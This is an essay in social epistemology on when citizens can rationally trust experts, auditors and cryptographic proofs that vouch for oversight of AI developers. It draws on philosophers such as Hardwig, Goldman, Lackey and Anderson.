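# When laypeople can rationally trust experts to vouch for oversight they cannot check

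## Oversight that citizens must take on the word of others

Companies that build advanced AI systems are starting to let outsiders check their work, and the public mostly learns the results from a short statement. Outsiders may test a model before its release or review a company's safety practices, and some proposals would add cryptographic proofs about how the company trained the model. Few people other than specialists could repeat these checks. Philosophers who work on social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, ask when it is reasonable to believe such a report.

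Take an invented announcement about an AI developer, Company X:

> "Independent assessors checked Company X's training run, a cryptographic proof confirms the result, no breach was found, and no secrets were revealed."

The announcement is an oversight claim, a statement that someone checked a developer's systems or conduct and found that they met some condition. The condition might be a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data in a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data. The announcement does not specify the condition.

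Real arrangements already resemble parts of the invented claim. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Both arrangements rely on human inspection, while the invented claim adds a proof, which is a different kind of check.

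### What a citizen would have to check

A citizen who wanted to confirm the announcement herself might begin with the mathematics. She would need to follow the argument that nobody could have produced the proof if the statement were false. Such arguments usually rest on problems that specialists believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers publish this work, but she lacks the years of training needed to understand it.

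The software is even harder for her to check. A program can implement a sound proof method incorrectly, so she would have to read the code that generated the proof, the code that checked it, and enough of Company X's training code to see that the proof is about the training run and not some simpler computation. The training code is a trade secret. For the hardware, she would have to know that the records came from the chips that did the training, and that the company wasn't doing more training on chips missing from the records. Company X will not let her inspect its data centre, and it has a respectable reason, since the same access would be useful to a thief.

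The scope of the inspection takes much less skill to understand. Assessors can truthfully report that they found no breach after either a thorough search or a glance, and anyone can see why it matters whether they had four days or twenty. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, disclosed these details about its work on OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, that SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment, and that, according to the disclosure standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. But such disclosures are voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers who give assessors non-public information typically do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence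 when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is disclosed afterwards.

The remaining question is whether the inspectors were honest, which no equation can help answer. The citizen would want to know who they were, what they stood to gain, and whether they would have reported a breach if they had found one. To find out, she would have to look into people she will probably never meet and may not be able to name.

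The citizen cannot check the mathematics because she lacks the skill, the scope because it is secret, or the software and hardware for both reasons. Removing one obstacle does little about the other. A professor of cryptography still cannot see Company X's training records, and a citizen who obtained them could not understand them. The professor is probably also a layperson about chip design. Almost everyone who believes the announcement, including experts, does so through epistemic dependence, meaning that they rely on other people's reasons, which they do not have and could not assess if they did.

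### Testimony, experts and evidence

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean roughly any case in which someone states something and a hearer may come to believe it on their word, not just what witnesses say in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road.

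Groups testify too. The same entry describes a United Nations commission whose members study different regions and publish a joint report. The report can contain a statement about all the regions together that no member believed, or had evidence for, until they read it in print. The announcement about Company X could easily be similar. The cryptographer knows about the proof and the inspector knows about the site visit, but the press officer who combined their claims into one sentence knows neither at first hand. Someone who believes the whole sentence is trusting the cryptographer and the inspector for different things, and trusting the press officer to have combined their claims accurately.

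The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A plant biologist who can identify an unfamiliar shrub as poison oak is an expert in this sense. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, since a person can have either without the other. A novice is someone who cannot use their own opinions in a field to judge the people who claim expertise in it. For example, most car owners are novices when two mechanics disagree about a gearbox.

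A novice can sometimes get evidence about the mechanics. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. She has some reason to believe him. Then she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. The sight of the traffic would be first-order evidence, which is evidence about the matter itself. The blindfold is second-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable the people reporting on the matter are. It has no bearing on the colour of any car, but it removes her reason for believing what he said.

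A related idea, higher-order evidence, concerns how reliable a thinker's own reasoning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Philosophers disagree about whether she should now doubt her conclusion, because the gauges support it as well as before. This puzzle mostly doesn't arise for a reader of Company X's announcement, because she has no direct evidence to reason from, only a report and whatever she can learn about the people behind it.

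A layperson can try to settle a question herself or judge the people who claim to have settled it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of training. This difficulty is why most philosophers who write about novices and experts have concentrated on second-order evidence, which is evidence about the experts themselves, though it is much less clear how far such evidence can take her.

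### Audits, attestations and proofs

People can vouch for an oversight claim in several ways, including through an audit. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An accountant who compares a charity's books with its bank statements is doing this on a small scale. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues separate two tasks within the audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

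An attestation is a signed statement by a device or an organisation that a certain program ran or a certain fact holds. A notary's stamp beneath a signature is a familiar example. A chip can make a similar statement with a digital signature that outsiders can trace to its manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. A simple version needs no computer. A woman has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, shows her one, hides it again, then brings out one of the two at random and asks whether he has switched. She can see the colour, so she always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>,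 or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

A neighbour who hears about the demonstration afterwards is in a weaker position than the friend, because the friend and the person giving the demonstration could have agreed on the answers beforehand. Some digital proofs avoid this problem by letting anyone with the right software check them, but most citizens would then be trusting whoever told them that the software was right. Proofs and audits each have their own limits, even for the people who carry them out, so it matters which parts of the announcement rely on proofs and which rely on audits.

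### Trusted, reliable and reasonably trusted

Discussions of public trust in AI oversight tend to conflate whether people trust the oversight, whether it is reliable, and whether citizens have good reason to think it is reliable.

A poll can show whether people trust the oversight, but its reliability depends on what the assessors did and how likely they were to catch a breach, not on what outsiders think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction, describing trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy, as the victims of any successful fraud did, and they can withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

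The encyclopedia entry calls trust well-grounded when the person trusted really is trustworthy, and justified when it is rational, for example because it is based on good evidence. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, since a careful person with good evidence may still trust a crook. Here, warranted trust means trust that the available evidence justifies.

Suppose two companies publish the same announcement about their oversight, word for word. At one, a competent team spent three months examining the training run and was free to report whatever it found. The other gave its assessors an afternoon and a slide presentation. The first company's oversight is far more reliable, but a citizen who has read only the announcements has no more reason to believe one than the other. To tell the companies apart, she needs other evidence that she can obtain.

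Whether people trust oversight, whether it is reliable, and whether they have good reason to trust it are separate questions. Confusing them can lead policymakers to treat higher trust as an improvement even when the oversight does not merit it. An advertising campaign, for example, could raise poll numbers without making bad inspections any better or giving anyone more reason to believe in them. A citizen deciding what to believe cannot observe how reliable the oversight is, and the poll numbers are irrelevant to her decision, but she can consider whether her evidence is good enough.

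### Why publishing everything would not settle the matter

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems and their developers, meaning trust that matches how far they deserve it. On this view, Company X could not enable people to judge for themselves just by publishing its records. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and interpreting the published ones takes expert judgement. For instance, a full account of how a safeguard against questions about biological weapons sometimes fails would also show people how to get round it, and developers already withhold some details of such threats for that reason. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where nobody outside can test them.

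Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. Readers don't have to trust them to accept their two main premises, though, because anyone can see that some details would help attackers and that most people could not read a training log.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her Reith Lectures, that openness can improve trust but can also add to the ways the public can be deceived. A company that releases ten thousand pages of records looks candid, and few readers will notice if the one page that mattered is missing.

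Publishing records still helps citizens who never read them, because they benefit from other people's scrutiny even if they don't understand it. Rival companies, hostile academics and graduate students can all go through public records, so anyone who makes a false claim runs a real risk of exposure.

Confidentiality removes most of the protection that comes from experts checking one another's work, which makes the question of warranted trust hard to avoid for AI companies. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) argues that technical policymaking can be legitimate in a democracy even though ordinary citizens cannot directly assess the science behind it, provided that they can reliably judge what trustworthy experts agree on. The paper's test case is climate change, where a great many scientists have examined published findings. By contrast, only a handful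 of people may ever have seen the inside of Company X's training run. A check that reveals no secrets protects the company and reassures anyone worried about theft, but other experts may be unable to repeat it.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report and send the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. This could make the investigation much better, but citizens would still see only the published account and have to take it on trust.

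Whether she has good reason to believe it depends on several further questions. The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind, so can it be rational at all to believe what one cannot check? If it can, how can a novice tell an expert from a pretender, and what exactly are the cryptographer and the auditor each vouching for? Do five assessors who agree give her more reason for belief than one if all five worked from the same file? How much should it count against the assessors if Company X paid them, chose what they saw and could veto what they published? What should she believe if experts disagree publicly about the result? Have these assessors ever caught a breach, and has anyone tested them by planting one? If she still does not believe the claim, could it be reasonable for her to accept the arrangement, acting and planning as if the claim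 were true while she keeps her doubts?

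## Whether it can be rational to believe what one cannot check

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though very few have read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can still be rational. He begins with a list of his own, such as that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

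### Good reason at second hand

Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none, but the layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has good reason to believe the claim. She may know, for example, that he carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig concludes that she then has good reason to believe the claim herself. A driver who takes a service station attendant's word that the oil is fine is in the same position, even though the attendant is not an expert.

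Unlike the driver, who could look at the dipstick, a layperson facing real expertise may have no way to check. Hardwig supposes that she hasn't made the inquiry, isn't competent to make it, can't judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not understand it. He says he is in this position with relativity, since he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he couldn't follow the physics however hard he tried. He still considers his belief in relativity rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

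This is a good argument against rejecting all second-hand belief. It doesn't help much with a particular case, because even when most reliance on experts is reasonable, there can be announcements that nobody should believe.

An expert's good reason to believe something passes to a layperson only if the layperson knows of nothing that undermines that reason. Kappel (2014) notes in *Believing on Trust* that the matching principle for knowledge is nearly trivial. If a citizen knows that a cryptographer knows that a proof is valid, the citizen can infer that it is valid, because nobody can know a falsehood. But a person can have good reason to believe something false. Suppose an auditor examines Company X's training records, which look complete, and finds no breach. A citizen later learns that the company forged the records. She knows that the auditor had good reason to believe that there was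 no breach, but she no longer has good reason to believe it herself.

### The case against working it out alone

A layperson could try to stop depending on experts by studying the subject and making up her own mind. This ideal is still popular. The Prindle Institute, an ethics institute, quotes the American politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. saying that "we need to stop trusting the experts" and that citizens of a democracy have an obligation to do their own research.

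Hardwig calls the ideal of thinking for oneself romantic. Someone who pursued it on every question would hold "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs", so rationality sometimes requires a person not to think for herself. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, gives the example of Luna, whose chemist friend tells her the molecular formula of caffeine. Luna could try to derive the formula from her own measurements, but she would be far more likely to get them wrong than to improve on her friend's answer.

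A patient who asks several doctors about a cardiologist doesn't regain her independence either, because she is then relying on more experts than before. Hardwig even thinks that a layperson who raises an objection must let the experts decide whether it succeeds, and may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her.

He allows exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided, he thinks she should suspend belief where she can. He thinks suspicions about motive matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments and detect the bias. This difference is smaller in AI oversight, where confidentiality can leave outside cryptographers almost as worried about the assessors' motives as the citizen is.

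The case for deference also depends on the question. A citizen needs a cryptographer to tell her whether a proof is valid, but she can see for herself that the company never said in its announcement which rule it kept. Deferring to the cryptographer on the mathematics gives her no reason to ignore that omission.

### How blind is the trust?

Hardwig returned to the subject in a 1991 paper. Goldman notes that Hardwig first describes trust in experts as "at least partially blind" and drops the qualification later in the paper. The trust is blind because only other people have some of the reasons that support the layperson's belief.

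The 1991 paper also makes the layperson's position depend on the expert's character. Rolin reports in *Trust in Science* that Hardwig requires a trustworthy source to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Competence alone isn't enough, because a cryptographer can know what a thorough check involves and still sign off on code she only skimmed.

Hardwig argued that better institutions reduce the need for experts to have good character but can't remove it, because no institution is "people-proof". He was replying to the view that strong incentives can take the place of character. On that view, scientists report honestly because fraud would ruin them, so a layperson needs to know only that the penalties work. Rolin describes a further objection from the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, which is that the incentive view assumes someone will always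 detect and punish misconduct. Journal reviewers don't audit every stage of an experiment, and universities and editors can impose discipline only locally.

Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions can each support rational trust, and that they work best together. A citizen will usually have more evidence about institutions. For example, she may be able to find out who can dismiss Company X's auditor, but she is unlikely to learn whether he is conscientious.

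### Reasons about the expert

Goldman objects to the word "blind" because it seems to imply that a layperson can't be justified in trusting an expert. He separates the expert's reasons for a conclusion, which he calls R, from a novice's reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons, which he calls R*. For the proof about Company X, R includes the mathematical argument and the results of checking the code. R* might include the cryptographer's record of finding flaws in similar systems. A novice can have R* with little or no grasp of R. Goldman doesn't claim that novices always have such reasons or can easily get them, but he lists five possible sources.

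The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hardwig's own formula requires the layperson to have good reasons to believe something about the expert, and those reasons are R*. She may still be able to assess the expert even though she cannot assess the evidence.

R* can still fall short of what the formula requires. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a speaker from relying on one. Trusting him means assuming that he has good reasons for what he says, while relying on him means assuming only that he can get good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters in this sense, knowing that even Ty Cobb, with a career average of .366, failed more often than he succeeded. Machery discusses only how scientists deal with one another, not the public, but the distinction also shows what the citizen's evidence may leave out. She may have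 excellent evidence that an audit team is skilled and honest, but she also needs evidence about what the team was able to do on this occasion.

Some philosophers think hearers can start with less evidence. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them if they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability. One reason for this default entitlement is that nobody, least of all a child, seems to have observed enough to establish that people generally tell the truth. Goldman isn't convinced the problem is so severe. A small child who hears "cat" can often see both the cat and the speaker looking at it, so she may gather a good deal of evidence that people talk about what they know.

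Even if the entitlement exists, it matters little in practice. Goldman observes that when a passer-by states a sophisticated theorem, it matters whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that people asking a stranger for directions quickly notice whether the stranger is a local.

Default entitlement doesn't help a citizen choose between experts who disagree. Suppose one cryptographer says the proof covers Company X's whole training run and another says it covers only part. The citizen is entitled by default to believe each of them, but she can't believe both, so she needs evidence about the two cryptographers. The entitlement is also too generous when nobody disagrees, because it would apply equally to an announcement based on a three-month inspection and one based on a slide presentation.

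### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig argues that the layperson's good reasons for a belief are not evidence for it, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when she learns that an expert has evidence for it. He adds that a chain of people who each cite someone else must end with a person who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a fact just by investigating what others believe about it.

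Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it. He proposes that when a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason for a claim, this is itself evidence for the claim. According to Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, recent work has mostly rejected the thesis too, because a reliable person's statement that something is true is evidence that it is.

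Almassi's view seems right, although Hardwig had a point. If someone phones to say that it's raining, the call is evidence for a person in a windowless office but adds nothing for a colleague who is watching the rain. Similarly, a cryptographer's word that a proof is correct is evidence for a citizen. But if a million citizens believe her, the case for the proof is no stronger than when she finished checking it, because treating their belief as further evidence would count her work repeatedly.

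Kappel considers a harder case, in which people have no adequate evidence about their sources. He thinks this is the case that really interested Hardwig. Members of a large research team, for example, often can't confirm that their colleagues did their parts properly, though they have no sign that anyone didn't. Kappel suggests that trust here is a disposition to believe what a source reports without inferring it from beliefs about the source. This disposition can produce knowledge if the person doesn't believe just anyone and would stop believing if she saw signs of trouble.

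His account relies on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. This explains how an experienced physicist could know a team's result without tracking every colleague's reliability. It is less reassuring about AI oversight, because few citizens have had a chance to learn which sources deserve belief. A reader who believes every announcement containing the word "cryptographic" is disposed to trust but can't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and she may not realize it. Warranted trust requires more than a disposition that happens to work, because it depends on the evidence a person has.

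### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

If the citizen has found a real expert, she might treat the expert's view as one consideration among several, or she might set her own reasons aside. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends setting them aside, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and Arnon Keren and Thomas Grundmann have taken similar positions. On this view, an authority's testimony gives a person a preemptive reason, one that replaces her other reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh the hurry against the law.

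The main argument for replacement is that it makes the layperson more accurate. Suppose an expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. If the layperson always adopts the expert's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no insight into which half to choose, she gets only 80. Raz concludes that a person can match the authority's performance only by letting its judgement replace hers entirely.

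Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that accuracy doesn't require a layperson to replace her own reasons with the expert's word. If she always gave his word more weight than her own reasons, she would also get 90 right, without setting any of those reasons aside. She could do even better by overruling him when she can see that what he says is absurd. If he says something plainly absurd twice and is wrong both times, overruling him on those two questions gets her 92.

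Lackey's larger worry is that replacement leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that her community is a better guide to the truth than she is. Lackey argues that, on Zagzebski's view, this person's belief in what the community teaches would then be rational. Replacement would also leave her with little evidence to rely on if she ever rejected the community's authority, because she would have had no reason to collect any other evidence.

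Zagzebski's answer to the problem of outrageous statements is that they can lose an authority his standing. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient trusts the doctor less than she trusts her own belief that this is too many. Lackey responds that many people keep trusting authorities who teach outrageous things. She also asks how the order could strike the patient as outrageous if the doctor's word had displaced everything else she knew about pills. To notice the absurdity, the patient has to weigh his order against her other evidence.

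Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony alongside other evidence, as a jury does. Advisers should be able to explain their reasons and answer questions, which gives laypeople more to judge them by. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who relies solely on a competent colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda may know the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it as an expert, because she can't answer the patient's questions. Company X's press officer would be in much the same position if a reporter asked what the proof covered.

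The adviser model has weaknesses too. A good salesman can explain things clearly and listen patiently, so these qualities don't show that an adviser can be trusted. Lackey says that an adviser must also be reliable, but reliability is the quality a novice finds hardest to judge. Weighing an adviser's word against other evidence also doesn't necessarily help the person who grew up among white supremacists, if nearly all her other evidence came from the same community.

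Worsnip offers two replies in defense of strong deference. First, it is easy to imagine one expert saying something absurd, but much harder to imagine the overwhelming majority of genuine experts doing so. If they did, a layperson might have to believe them, since scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. Second, he thinks people who are outright incompetent to assess some evidence do better not to try. A person without the training to interpret climate data makes a mistake by drawing her own conclusions from it, even if they turn out to be correct.

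The announcement about Company X falls between these cases. The citizen can't competently assess the proof, so she should give no weight to her own impression of the mathematics. But the few assessors who saw the evidence aren't a broad scientific consensus, so she should still consider what else she knows. If the company admitted last month that some of its chips were missing from its records, she should still count that as evidence, even when an authority vouches for the company.

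### A chain of five people

Experts depend on one another as well. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. He represents this kind of dependence as a network in which each person knows one piece and takes the others on trust. The claim that Company X kept its training run below a limit on computing power could rest on a similar network:

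- A hardware engineer establishes that the chips' records of the run are genuine.
- A cryptographer relies on the engineer and establishes that, if the records are genuine, the recorded training stayed below the limit.
- An auditor establishes that the company used no other chips for the run.
- A journalist combines their findings and reports that the company kept to the limit.
- A citizen reads the article and believes it.

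None of them has all the evidence. Hardwig says that in such a case, either people can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

Whichever description is right, the risk of error accumulates. Suppose each of the five people, including the citizen who has to understand the article, has a 95% chance of doing their part correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. For that chance to reach 95%, each person would have to be about 99% reliable.

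The 95% figure is only an illustration, and a citizen who has no idea how reliable the engineer is can't calculate a total. The resulting 77% is the chance that every link holds. The claim could still be true if a link failed, because a company might obey a limit that nobody checked properly. If the claim were true in half of the cases where a link failed, its overall chance of being true would be about 89%. If links usually failed because the company was hiding something, that chance would be much closer to 77%.

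Dropping the assumption of independence changes the result less than one might expect. All five would succeed 75% of the time if no two ever failed together, and 95% of the time if they always failed together.

Adding people can help much more. The following figures apply if each added person is also 95% reliable, failures are independent, and one correct check is enough because whoever finds a problem can convince the others.

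| Arrangement | Chance that every part of the job gets done correctly at least once |
|---|---|
| One person for each part | 77% |
| A second cryptographer | 81% |
| Two complete chains that never consult each other | 95% for at least one whole chain |
| Two people for each part, with everyone able to consult both | 99% |

With two people for each part, the job fails only if both people responsible for the same part fail. Two separate chains are less reliable because they can also both fail by breaking at different parts, such as at the engineer in one and the journalist in the other.

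Backups help only to the extent that they work independently. A second cryptographer who copies the first leaves the figure at 77%. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that mathematicians gain from having several experts check a proof because people with different backgrounds check in different ways. Backups also can't compensate for a part of the job that only one person is allowed to do. If Company X admits a single auditor who is 95% reliable, the chance that every link holds can't exceed 95%, however many cryptographers check the proof.

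## Whether a novice can tell an expert from a pretender

The figures for the chain of five people depend on each person being competent, and a citizen needs some reason to think they are. Goldman finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more accurate beliefs about a field than the vast majority of people and also knows a substantial amount about it. If most people believed twelve falsehoods about encryption and Jones believed only ten, that alone wouldn't make him an expert.

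Someone who meets this standard is largely right about a field's main questions, such as whether a certain AI model would deceive its users. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. A journalist who has read every paper on deceptive AI could be an expert in this sense and still misjudge a particular model.

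In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann objects to defining experts by their true beliefs. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but is close friends with Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Andrew answers any question Max asks, so Max can form true beliefs about almost anything in mathematics. Yet Max isn't an expert, because he can't do the mathematics. Grundmann proposes that experts have more evidence than most people, reason better from it, and are competent as a result. The difference between Max and an expert hardly matters to someone who just wants Andrew's answer, but it does matter when Andrew and another mathematician disagree, because Max has nothing of his own to add.

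Neither definition mentions reputation. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik argue that nobody has expert authority on matters affecting the public unless the public trusts them. Watson (2025) points out in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that this view, taken literally, raises unanswerable questions, such as how many people have to trust someone. If large groups trusted creationists and evolutionary biologists equally, both would apparently have authority while contradicting each other. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. Likewise, the best judge of Company X's training run could be someone the public has never heard of, and a citizen with little but reputation to go on would struggle to identify that person.

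### The novice and two experts

Goldman considers a novice who faces two people who both claim to be experts but disagree on a question. She can't become an expert before she has to decide. He asks whether she can be justified in finding one of them more credible on that question, and what could justify her.

Experts have an easier task when they judge one another because they can start from their own opinions, which gives them two methods that a novice lacks. A cryptographer who knows that an encryption method is insecure will think less of a colleague who recommends it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this direct calibration. The cryptographer can also consult people whose judgement she has already tested against her own, which Kitcher calls indirect calibration.

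Goldman compares her to a juror who must choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can learn whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same for experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' ratings of them, including formal credentials
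- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging experts by their arguments

A novice who listens to two experts argue will hear some claims that she can check and many that she can't. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice can't tell for herself whether it is true. He calls it exoteric if it lies outside their field, where she may be able to check it. "Nobody could have forged this proof" is esoteric for most citizens, while "The announcement doesn't name the limit" is exoteric. Esoteric statements can be easy to understand. Anyone can follow the claim that a proof leaves out half of Company X's chips, but few people could find out whether it does.

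A novice is directly justified in believing an argument's conclusion if she has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support it. This rarely happens in expert disputes, because the premises are often too specialized for her to assess and the experts usually disagree about how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

A novice can get indirect justification from the way the experts argue. Suppose one expert has an answer to every point her rival makes, while he never manages to answer hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are any good, but might still conclude that the first expert is more likely to be right, because her knowing more best explains the performance. Goldman thinks this inference can be reasonable, though not conclusive.

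He trusts speed and smoothness much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Coaching can make smoothness useless as a sign of expertise. Suppose a novice hears a speaker drawn at random from 100 experts and 100 pretenders, and 90 of the experts and 60 of the pretenders answer objections smoothly. A smooth speaker then has a 60% chance (90 in 150) of being an expert, compared with 50% before speaking. If coaching raises the number of smooth pretenders to 90, the chance drops back to 50%.

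Grundmann gives skill in debate no substantial weight, since a quack may debate as well as an expert or better. A novice who tried to count only the good objections and correct answers would need expertise to recognise them.

In *The Humility Heuristic*, Skipper suggests a different sign: people worth trusting admit what they don't know. A pretender can learn to sound modest too, so specific admissions are more useful than general ones. For example, SecureBio's disclosure about its shortened assessment gave readers specific information about how far to rely on the result.

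### Credentials and ratings

Goldman treats degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as ratings by other experts. An institution certifies a student when it judges that she has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A credential therefore shows that she broadly agrees with the people who awarded it, and its value depends on whether they are experts themselves.

This could go on forever, with each expert's standing depending on someone else's. Goldman's solution is to start with a few experts whose successes novices can see for themselves. If those experts train or vouch for others, a novice has some reason to trust the others too. Without such a starting point, credentials can mean very little. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their profession's heavy use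 of credentials.

When the bodies that award credentials are reliable, a credential can be much better evidence of expertise than a smooth answer, because it is harder to fake. If 80 of 100 experts and 10 of 100 pretenders hold a doctorate in the field, then 80 of the 90 people with doctorates are experts, so someone with a doctorate has about an 89% chance of being an expert.

Even then, Grundmann notes, a credential mainly reflects what someone could do in the past. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he denied that HIV causes AIDS. A qualified person may also make a particular judgement without using her expertise. For example, an assessor may have a doctorate but not have opened Company X's files.

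Credentials are scarce in AI evaluation, and assessors often have qualifications from neighbouring fields. A doctorate in biology is good evidence that an assessor can recognise dangerous laboratory instructions, but much weaker evidence that she knows how to test for a model's full capabilities. An auditor from a consulting firm may know how to examine a company's procedures without knowing which ones keep an AI system under control.

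Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field where she lacks competence. A novice may not notice, because the borders between fields are unclear. Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Knowing Happer's training isn't enough to tell whether he is trespassing, since climate science draws heavily on physics. AI assessment draws on so many fields that the same uncertainty could arise about almost anyone who does it.

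### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about what laypeople can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she proposes that they judge scientists in four ways:

- Expertise: scientists trained in the field outrank those with doctorates in other subjects. Active researchers rank higher still, and leaders of the field rank highest.
- Honesty: conflicts of interest, plagiarism, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents all count against a scientist.
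- Epistemic responsibility: a responsible scientist answers objections, submits work to peer review and doesn't withhold data without a good reason.
- Consensus: laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree, and then accept the consensus even if a few scientists dissent.

A layperson can apply parts of this without knowing the science. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and claims that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Anyone can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist. Similarly, a critic might ask Company X how it knows that nobody trained the model on unrecorded chips. If a spokesperson replies that a cryptographic proof confirms the result, a citizen can tell that this doesn't answer the question.

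Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply her criteria to climate change. She also reports a gap between scientific consensus and American public opinion, so she isn't claiming that people generally reach the right conclusion.

Climate change suits her criteria unusually well, partly because major scientific bodies have summarised the findings. A 2015 dispute in Ghana was much harder to judge. The country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of two Ebola vaccines, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include renowned scientists, objected that one trial wasn't safe. Both bodies could call on real experts, but the public heard mainly from the institutions. A ranking of individual scientists is little help to someone who doesn't know which of them reached the conclusion.

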